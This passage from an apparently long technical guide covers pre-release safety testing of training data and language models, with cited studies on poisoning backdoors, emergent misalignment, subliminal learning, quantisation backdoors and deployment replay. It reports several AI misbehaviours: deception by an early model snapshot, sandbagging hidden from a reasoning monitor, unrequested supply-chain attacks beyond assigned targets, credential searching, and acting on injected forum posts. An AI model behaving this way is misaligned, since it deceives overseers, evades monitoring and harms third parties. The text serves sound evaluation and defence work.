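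A developer that required the trial model to produce less than 10% unsafe pictures would reject even clean data. Comparing the trial model with a matched model shows how much the batch itself adds. The comparison also depends less on which grader is used. The four graders disagreed by a factor of about two on how many pictures were unsafe, but all four found that the rate rose as the share of unsafe pictures in the training data went from 0% to 1.2% to 5%.

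### Planted documents and the size of the trial

A trial can use a random tenth of the batch to test for a hazard that depends on the proportion of harmful items, because the sample has about the same proportion as the whole batch. A random tenth doesn't work for a hazard that depends on the number of harmful items, because it contains only about a tenth of them. If somebody has planted 250 documents in the batch, the sample contains about 25.

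Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each planted document paired a trigger phrase with meaningless text. At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not form. A trial on a tenth of the batch could therefore show no backdoor even if training on the full batch would produce one. The developer can use a smaller model for the trial, since the smallest model was as vulnerable as the largest, but the trial has to include every document that might be planted.

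The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that it mattered far less than the number of planted examples.

Training a small model on the data can reveal a backdoor only if the tests include its trigger, so it is a poor way to discover an unknown backdoor. It works well for checking a suspicion. For example, if a search finds 300 documents that all contain the same odd phrase, the developer can train a small model on them and test how it responds to that phrase.

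Anthropic, which took part in the study, claims the finding only for simple backdoors that cause low-stakes behaviour. Planting more complicated behaviours may take more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the safety training that usually follows.

### Narrow bad data and broad bad behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on harmful data about one subject can make it behave badly on others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues recount that in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not, nor did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes.

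*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) restricts the term "misalignment" to a genuine change in behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training data. A model that has only lost some ability may also give strange answers, which a grader can mistake for bad intentions. A trial should therefore compare the model with one fine-tuned on harmless data of the same kind.

Nobody has found a fixed amount of bad data that causes the effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes models trained on 5% of a set of harmful examples. One selection led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while another of the same size led to them only 20% of the time. The most influential examples also differed between model families and sizes, so a small trial model may react most strongly to different documents than the full-size model does.

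Diluting the bad data can hide the effect from an ordinary test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were harmful, all for the same kind of dish. General questions unrelated to food no longer revealed the misalignment. It reappeared when the questions contained cues related to the harmful recipes, and more often when the harmful share was larger.

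The usual test for misalignment is poorly suited to checking a batch of data, because researchers typically ask only eight general questions and sample many answers to each. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, used 50 answers per question, or 400 in all. If none of the 400 is misaligned, the zero-failure bound on the rate of misaligned answers is 0.75%, but it applies only to those eight questions. A developer should add questions that share the batch's subjects, style and format. If part of the batch is medical advice, the trial should include general questions asked by a nurse or laid out like a patient leaflet.

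The order of the training data also matters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) alternated between bad and good data, and found that misalignment jumped soon after each switch to bad data and faded soon after the return to good data. The paper takes this as a sign that the misalignment is superficial and brittle. This is somewhat reassuring if the developer will train on a lot of clean data after the batch being tested. But a trial that ends with clean data could miss the effect the same batch would have at the end of the real run.

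### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and this text can pass on traits that no reader would notice in it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for one animal or a tendency towards misalignment, and had it produce unrelated material such as lists of numbers. They filtered out any references to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. They also trained a second student on material from an ordinary teacher. The first student showed the trait more often than the second when asked neutral questions, an effect that Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning.

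Later work disagrees about when subliminal learning happens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must have started training from the same weights, because otherwise they wouldn't link the same hidden regularities to the same traits. If so, a developer would mainly need to worry about text from models closely related to its own. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested this with Pythia, a family of open models, and found that the trait still passed when teacher and student had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order. This experimental result is stronger evidence than an argument that the trait shouldn't pass.

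*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) questions whether the effect occurs outside LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when the added set was medium-sized, and it vanished when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on whether the test included the same standing instructions as the training examples. If this holds generally, a developer that runs its trial with LoRA to save money may find a trait that the full run would not produce.

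The effect's strength also varies by trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher paraphrased ordinary text instead of writing numbers. Of five animal preferences, two passed to the student strongly, two passed weakly, and the fifth showed no significant effect. The researchers could not rule out slight differences in meaning between the paraphrases, and they did not test any trait that matters for safety. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), traits usually faded or held steady when each student taught the next. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

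A test for the teacher's trait alone can miss a change in the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student often picks up a related trait instead of the same one. A trial on machine-written data should therefore use the same starting model and fine-tuning method as the real run, and test the trained model with a broad set of questions.

### What filtering achieved

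Trial training can also show whether removing harmful data had the intended effect. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one with documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one without. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%, filtering out the documents reduced the score from 33.7% to 30.8%, eliminating a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Filtering did not make the models significantly worse at general knowledge, writing or programming.

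One result from Chen and colleagues supports testing a filter by its effect on a model. They compared most of their six document classifiers on examples written by a language model. A large model with written instructions did best, followed by a much smaller fine-tuned model. They used the small model to scan all the data, then tried adding the large one as a second check. The combined filter slightly increased hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it, so a developer that chose its filter by its score on the examples would have made the data worse without noticing. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial examples.

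O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a blunter filter on models with 6.9 billion weights. It removed any document containing two or more terms from a list about hazardous biology, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective version used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the last stage, and removed 5.0% of that stage's documents instead of 9.4%. The filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered one, which meant repeating a little of it. On one form of the test, in which the models rated each possible answer separately, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated knowledge.

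The unfiltered model was trained until it scored 50% on the public version of the test, which left plenty of room for filtering to lower the score. A smaller model might have scored 25% whether or not its training data was filtered, in which case the trial would have shown nothing about the data.

Unless researchers check the test itself, they can mistake skill at taking tests for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When they fine-tuned a filtered model on deliberately false biology documents, hoping to confuse it, its score often rose. They suspect that the false documents had taught it to recognise likely answers.

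Filtering removes knowledge from the model but not the ability to use it. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the query, the filtered models did well. A product that can search the web therefore gains less from filtering. (Filtering also made the models harder to retrain for harmful purposes, which matters when a developer publishes weights.)

### Tracing harm to individual examples

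When a trial reveals harm, the developer wants to know which documents caused it. Retraining without each document in turn would take 10 million runs. A faster method uses gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the direction of change in the weights that would most increase the model's error on that example. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

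Suppose that g_a is the gradient of a training example, g_b is the gradient of an unsafe answer, and η (eta) is the size of the step. Training on the example changes the weights by −η × g_a, which changes the model's error on the unsafe answer by approximately

−η × (g_a · g_b)

The dot product g_a · g_b is large and positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Training on the example then lowers the error on the unsafe answer, so the model becomes more likely to give it. The developer can therefore rank examples by this product, even those that share no words with the unsafe answer.

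Reddy and colleagues reduced the computation enough to apply this method to Tulu 3, a dataset of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They used a small model with 0.6 billion weights, calculated gradients only for its last four blocks of layers and compressed the results, which took about an hour on eight processors. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients most resembled those of a collection of unsafe answers, and named the remainder SafeTulu. To test it, they fine-tuned models three times each on different selections of the data and attacked them with text designed to break their refusals. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

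| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language model that read the examples | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion weights | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo, 1 billion | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

The column for random removal is an important control because, for the largest model, removing a random fifth of the data accounts for nearly half of the apparent improvement. SafeTulu still did better than the grader that read the examples, and the models mostly kept their other abilities.

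Removing more data did not help. When the filter removed 40%, attacks on the smaller Llama model succeeded 39% of the time, slightly more often than with all the data. Past some point, the filter probably discards examples that support safety. Even when it removed only 20% of the data, it discarded about two-fifths of two subsets intended for safety training, including plain refusals. This may be because refusals concern the same topics as unsafe answers. A high score therefore doesn't prove that an example is harmful, but it should prompt a developer to run another trial without the high-scoring examples.

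Tracing emergent misalignment this way gave uneven results. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of misaligned answers from models trained on the insecure code. In a Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The method also needs examples of the harm, so it can't find a kind of bad behaviour nobody has seen yet.

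### When a trial fails to predict the full run

Testing data this way assumes that a small or short trial resembles the full run. Friedrich and colleagues tested their image generators throughout training, so their results show what a shorter trial would have found. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures that were unsafe for each share of unsafe images in the training data.

| Training steps | 0% unsafe images | 0.6% | 1.21% | 9.6% |
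|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| 50,000 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 23.5 | 28.8 |
| 75,000 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| 100,000 | 15.6 | 18.4 | 20.0 | 25.4 |

At 25,000 steps, a quarter of the full run, the first three versions were indistinguishable, and a second seed also showed no gap between 0% and 1.21%. A developer that stopped there would have concluded that 1.21% of unsafe images does no harm. Including a strong known dose would not have revealed this mistake, because the test could already detect the 9.6% dose. The known dose has to be about as small as the effect the developer wants to rule out. At 12,500 steps, every version would have passed, because the generators produced only noise, which the grader never flagged as unsafe.

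The size of the model mattered less. With three times as many weights, the gap between the 0% and 1.21% versions was 3.4 points instead of 4.0. Using much less data distorted the result. At the same share of unsafe images, a generator trained on nearly 8 million images produced 20.6% unsafe pictures, and one trained on 1 million produced a similar 21.5%. One trained on 100,000 produced 23.5%. These figures come from one type of image generator, and a threefold increase in size is small compared with the step from a trial language model to a leading one.

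Later training can also undo much of the benefit a trial measured. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all their generators on about 3,000 attractive, entirely safe pictures. The unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the 0% version and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the 1.21% version. The gap between them shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3, so a trial that ended before this fine-tuning would have overstated how much the clean data helped the finished generator.

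The trial's prediction can fail because a difference appears only in the full run, appears only in the trial, or has a different size in each. The developer can reduce this risk by running the trial at two or three model sizes and testing several checkpoints. It should rely on the result only if the difference has stopped changing as training continues and is similar across model sizes. The trial should also include the later stages of training. The batch should be mixed with other data as it will be in the full run, because some data has an effect only in a mixture.

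The developer should also write down what it expects of the full-size model. Suppose that five trial runs of each version show a political shift of 0.5 points, with a margin of error of 1.2. The developer would then predict a shift of at most 1.7 points. Training a second full-size model without the batch to check this would cost too much, but the developer can keep the batch out until late in the run and save a checkpoint just before adding it. It can then train briefly from that checkpoint twice, once with the batch and once with other data, and compare the results. If the shift is 3 points, the trial failed to predict how the batch would affect the full-size model, and the developer can return to the checkpoint and finish training without the batch.

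## Making the tested model match the released one

A test result describes one checkpoint run under particular conditions. Between testing and release, a developer may train the model further, compress it, rewrite its instructions, connect it to new tools or turn on filters that were off during testing. Each change can raise or lower the harm rate, so the developer has to decide whether the earlier result still applies or whether to repeat the test.

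### Early and final checkpoints

Outside testers often receive a model before it is finished, because training may continue until shortly before launch. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the testing report published with the model, describes one such case. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot. It deceived so often when deception would help it reach its goal that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic attributed the deception largely to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions. It reported that later training had mostly corrected the problem, and released a later version.

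Apollo's result showed what to retest in the released version, but not that this version was unsafe. The best way to check such a fix is to repeat the test that revealed the fault, because a better result on a different test may only mean that the second test is less sensitive. A clean result on an early checkpoint is weak evidence about the final one, since later training can introduce faults as well as remove them. For example, the image generators described earlier produced more unsafe pictures after fine-tuning on about 3,000 entirely safe ones.

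A quick check of the final checkpoint can't show that it still meets a strict limit. Suppose the developer in the running example has run 1.1 million tests without a dangerous dose, enough to meet its limit of 2.7 in a million, and then trains the model a little more. Running 3,000 clean tests on the new checkpoint would exclude only rates above one in 1,000, a limit about 370 times weaker. The developer should therefore use short tests to find faults in early checkpoints, stop training, and run the long tests on the weights it will release.

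Pooling results from several checkpoints can hide the same problem. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of a check for models that refuse or deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from a mixture that included two partly trained checkpoints and the final one. If the final checkpoint supplied a quarter of the transcripts and none showed the behaviour, its zero-failure bound would be 1.2%, four times the 0.3% bound calculated from all 1,000.

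OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more specific about which versions testers used. Apollo had a "near-final, representative version" of Astra for three days. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had a pre-release checkpoint, a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses requests, and two configurations with safeguards. Outsiders still have to take OpenAI's word that the near-final version was representative, because the card doesn't describe what changed afterwards.

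Compression also changes the weights. Developers often store each weight with fewer digits, which is called quantisation, so that the model runs on cheaper computers. Most answers stay much the same, but a model that only just refuses a request may comply after compression. Someone can also exploit the difference deliberately. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) describes models that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code once compressed. Compression seldom adds ability, so evidence that the full model lacks a dangerous skill usually applies to the compressed one too. But a low harm rate in the full model doesn't show that the compressed one is equally safe, so the developer should measure the rate again on each version that users will receive.

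### Carrying a result from one model to another

Developers sometimes rely on tests of a stronger model when they release a weaker one. OpenAI did not run its most demanding biology tests on GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in Astra's family, because Luna scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the lower threshold. Anthropic argues in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the risk is low partly because the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Anthropic (2026) had made a similar argument for Claude Opus 4.8 by comparing it with Claude Mythos Preview.

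This saves a lot of testing, and it is reasonable for capabilities if the developer compares the models on each dangerous skill, because a model that is weaker overall may still be better at one of them.

The argument fails for propensity, because a less capable model can behave worse. OpenAI gave several models a browsing task in which they could find a simulated message board with posts urging them to take unauthorised actions, such as disclosing private information. In runs where the model found the board, Astra never took these actions, but GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper and less capable model from the same family, did so in 11%. A developer that tested only Astra and assumed the rest of the family was at least as safe would have missed this.

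### The same weights under different conditions

Even when the weights stay the same, the result depends on how the developer sets up the test. The table gives examples from OpenAI's tests of Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What OpenAI measured | One condition | Another condition |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's score on questions about practical biology | 63.3%, counting refusals as wrong | 90.0%, counting refusals as right |
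| Requests to demonstrate a software attack that Astra completed | 2.4% with standard access | 92% with access for vetted defenders |
| Office tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol did something harmful that the user had not asked for | 18.8% without a confirmation policy | 8.0% with the policy |
| The same for Astra | 3.4% without the policy | 3.0% with the policy |

Whether Astra crosses OpenAI's 80% warning level on the biology test depends on how the grader counts refusals. OpenAI uses the higher of the resulting scores as a cautious upper limit on what the model knows. Testers can also avoid the problem by using a version that doesn't refuse.

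The confirmation policy is part of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. It tells the model when to stop and ask the user, for example before buying something. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes by more than half but barely changed Astra's. If OpenAI had assumed the policy would cut Astra's rate as much as Sol's, it would have predicted a rate of about 1.4%, less than half the real one. A developer should test each new model with the system prompt it will use. If customers can write their own prompts, the developer should also test the model with no system prompt and with badly written ones.

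A model with safeguards such as filters needs to be tested both with them on, to measure what ordinary users receive, and with them off, to measure what someone could get by evading them. If the filters only block answers, the harm rate without them is an upper limit on the rate with them. But a low rate with the filters on does not show that the rate is low with them off. For example, a clean result under standard access would reveal very little about what Astra does for people in the vetted defenders' programme.

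Multiplying the two failure rates can also mislead. Suppose a model answers one harmful request in 1,000 and a filter misses 5% of harmful answers. Together they would let through one in 20,000, but only if the 5% miss rate holds for the answers that get past the model's refusals. A well-disguised request may get past both. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its filters to make shared failures less likely. The developer still has to test the two together to learn whether this worked.

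Time and tools matter most for agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have ended in failure. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the public version.

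In late September, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that use Astra but run continuously and follow up on work by email and text message. The weights had passed earlier tests, but OpenAI ran new ones because a continuously running agent is exposed to more hostile material. In one test, OpenAI sent the agent 500 emails, including 166 attacks, in each of 100 runs, and no attack succeeded. Because attacks within a run are not independent, this rules out only attacks succeeding in more than about 3% of runs.

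A clean result usually also applies to shorter tasks with fewer tools and narrower permissions, as long as the instructions and safeguards stay the same. A developer that gives the model more time, more tools or broader permissions should repeat the test.

### Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test that shows why a harm rate should be reported with the conditions it was measured under. AISI gave models a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every response from the outside world, so the tested models could not reach any real system. AISI counted how often a tested model went beyond its assigned targets and carried out a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on open-source software that other people depend on.

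AISI found that Astra did this without being asked, and more often than earlier OpenAI models. The situation was designed to tempt the models, so the result does not show how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use.

A small change to the instructions made a large difference. OpenAI reports that, in the same evaluation, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The second result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%. That result is relevant to customers who always state such limits, but the first is a better guide for the many users who will not think to forbid something they never expected.

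Even the ranking of the two models depends on the scenario. OpenAI built its own test from very hard security exercises, planted a tempting shortcut in a system outside the assigned target, and ran the test without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI found Astra, the newer model, much better behaved, while AISI found it worse. A developer that had seen only one of these results would have reached the wrong general conclusion about which model stays within its limits.

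More realistic test conditions can put other people at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an earlier test with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had named the networks the agents could attack, but OpenAI explains that nobody explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. A simulation avoids this danger, although a model may detect that it isn't real.

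### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model detects that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the measured harm rate no longer applies to ordinary use.

Evaluators usually measure awareness by having another language model read the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and flag any mention of being tested. In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's real tendencies, because Astra showed so much awareness and Apollo had so little time to test it.

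A developer can try to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by comparing runs whose reasoning mentions the test with runs whose reasoning doesn't. This works only if the model writes down what it has noticed. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, and both lowered their scores from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI then told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The experiment doesn't show that Astra would do this without being told to, but it does show that innocent-looking reasoning is no longer good evidence that a model tried to answer correctly.

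A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its environment might be fake and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If Astra attacked only because it believed nothing was real, the test would overstate the danger. There is reason to be cautious about discounting such attacks, however. According to OpenAI's account of AISI's findings, other companies' models in earlier security incidents wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

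Running more tests of the same kind does little to solve this. Kaur notes that if a model switches to one way of behaving once it infers that it is being tested, every result depends on that single switch. A million clean answers may then provide little more evidence than a few. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) proves more generally that a pass bounds behaviour during the test, but not behaviour that changes afterwards.

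### Replaying real conversations

One response is to build the test from real conversations. Testers usually write their own questions to probe for weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* explains that such questions don't reflect what users type and are easy for models to recognise as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) instead start from conversations people had with an earlier model. They remove identifying details, delete the old model's last answer and have the new model write a replacement. Graders then count how many of the new answers are harmful.

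OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents simulated deployment as an addition to targeted tests. Its main advantage is that the developer can check the forecast after release by taking the same measurement on real traffic. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst forecasts off by about a factor of ten. The method had mixed success against the much simpler forecast that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

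A typical error of a factor of 1.5 is small enough for the method to be useful for common harms. If the replay predicts 100 abusive answers a day, the developer should plan for 150, with a wider margin if a tenfold error would be serious. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, or five times a day for the example model. The developer's limit for dangerous doses is lower, at 2.7 in a million, so checking it requires the methods for rare events in the next section.

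Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. OpenAI reconstructed 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, and used a language model to imitate the tools' responses. OpenAI then had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from the same point. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. If the two models were equally prone to serious misbehaviour, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 1,000 times. Although Astra's total was lower, it searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

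To check how realistic the replay was, OpenAI showed a judge model a replayed run beside the original and asked which was real. The judge chose Astra's replayed run 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI puts less weight on this comparison because several models had produced the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness of a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

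A replay has weaknesses that better simulation won't remove. The older model helped write the conversation before the new one takes over, so the test can miss harm that the new model would have led up to gradually. People also ask a more capable model for different things. OpenAI cautions that its staff's coding tasks differ from outside customers' work and treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use. A replay is therefore most reliable when the new model replaces a similar one for the same users.

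A developer launching its first product has no past conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats also gave useful forecasts, so outside researchers can run such tests without a company's private records.

### What others could make of published weights

Other people can alter published weights, so the released model may end up existing in many versions. The developer needs to test the most harmful version that somebody could plausibly make.

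*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity before publishing the models in August 2025. OpenAI removed the model's tendency to refuse, then trained one version on biology tasks with access to web browsing and another on security exercises in a coding environment.

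OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with closed and open models. It performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. Compared with open models that were already available, it may have raised biological capability slightly, but it did not substantially advance what was possible. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

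If OpenAI judged o3 correctly, the comparison with o3 supports an absolute claim, that gpt-oss would stay below a fixed threshold even if deliberately misused. The comparison with other open models supports only the relative claim that publishing gpt-oss adds little to the existing danger, and as described earlier, that baseline rises with each release. The study's main strength is that OpenAI probably knows more about training models than most attackers do. But its result is still a lower limit on what others could achieve, because they can keep trying for years and use methods that did not exist in 2025.

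SecureBio's tests of the helpful-only Astra are a newer and milder equivalent. In one, the model had to reproduce biological AI systems from published papers. It reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. Such tests show what a user might obtain by getting past the refusals, but not what the model could do after someone trained it specifically for harm. They cover much of the risk if the weights stay on OpenAI's computers, but would not be enough to justify publishing the weights.

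A developer planning to publish a model's weights should decide in advance how much computing power, data and expertise an attacker might have, then use the same resources to try to make the model dangerous. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the weights, even if the change was meant to make the model safer. The data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, made harmful retraining harder, but a developer can measure how much harder only by trying it. The dangerous capability found in the test should also be well below the acceptable limit, to allow for better fine-tuning methods later.

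## Estimating how often a model gives a rare harmful answer

A tester cannot tell from replayed conversations whether a model meets a limit as low as the developer's 2.7 dangerous doses in a million answers. Such a rate varies by chance both because users send different queries and because the model can answer the same query differently each time. A tester can separate these two sources of chance by sending one query repeatedly to estimate its query risk, the probability that the model answers that query harmfully.

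### Asking the same question many times

Safety tests usually take only one or a few answers per query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this misses. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test suite, without any tricks to get around refusals. For each request, they first took one "greedy" answer, in which the model picks the most probable word at every step, and then drew 10,000 answers at random. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

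| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers sampled per request can also change which model looks safer. With few answers, the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but with 1,000 answers it gave them to more.

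A request counts toward these figures if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so Llama-3.1-8B's 74% doesn't mean that it complies with 74% of harmful requests. The query risk of a counted request may be as low as about one in 10,000. The count also depends heavily on the grader, a language model trained to score answers. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even for a model that always refused. The Olmo result suggests that the grader is better than this, because wrongly flagging more than about one Olmo answer in 50,000 would alone have pushed Olmo's figure above 17.9%. False flags at that rate couldn't explain most of Llama's 74.0%, but the grader may make more mistakes on Llama's style of refusal.

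Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compares repeated sampling to the stress tests that engineers run on electronics, which expose weak parts sooner by heating or shaking them. One such stress for a language model is a higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. A developer that wants to know the harm rate in deployment has to sample at the temperature it will use in deployment. Broadwater found that models with similar scores on an ordinary benchmark could fail at substantially different rates under repeated sampling, although gibberish also counted as a failure. The paper also warns that repeated answers may not be fully independent, for example because of a temporary fault in the serving system, and that this would make the usual confidence intervals too narrow.

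Repeated sampling is simple, but it requires many answers when harm is rare. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the estimated query risk is one in 1,000, with an exact 95% interval from 0.48 to 1.8 in 1,000. If the true query risk is one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers will contain no harmful answers 37% of the time.

### Sampling from a model that errs more often

Importance sampling can reduce the number of answers needed for this estimate. The tester draws answers from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer to correct for the modification.

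For a given query, let p(x) be the probability that the real model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the modified model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The query risk R is the total probability of all the harmful answers:

R = Σ p(x) × h(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the total unchanged, provided that q(x) isn't zero for any harmful answer that the real model could give:

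R = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the modified model, in which each harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The tester therefore draws k answers from the modified model and calculates

estimate of R = (1/k) × Σ w(xᵢ) × h(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

To find the weight w, the tester needs the probability of the whole answer under each model. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words.

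Suppose the tester draws 500 answers from the modified model and 100 are harmful. Each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely to come from the modified model as from the real one, so its weight is 0.0005. The estimated rate for the real model is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the real model would include an average of 0.05 harmful ones, and about 95% of such samples would contain none.

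Because the weights in this example are equal, the estimate has a margin of error of about 18%. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million answers, 2,500 times as many, to match that. Real weights vary widely, which removes most of this advantage. Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

They also tested it on harmless queries that can lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two faults. To measure accuracy, they had to compare its estimates with those from 10,000 plainly sampled answers per query. For harmful requests, they left out every query for which none of those 10,000 answers was harmful, so the comparison provides little evidence about the accuracy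 of estimates far below one in 10,000.

### When a few weights dominate the estimate

Like the weighted estimates used for batches of data, an importance-sampling estimate is correct on average but can be badly wrong in a single sample. The main danger is that the real model gives some kind of harmful answer more often than the modified model does. Suppose the real model gives the harmful answers in the example plus another kind, which appears once in 1,000 answers from the real model but only once in 100,000 from the modified one. A sample of 500 answers from the modified model will contain none of this kind 99.5% of the time, and the tester will report a query risk of about one in 10,000 when the true figure is 11 times as high. If the sample includes one such answer, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 20%.

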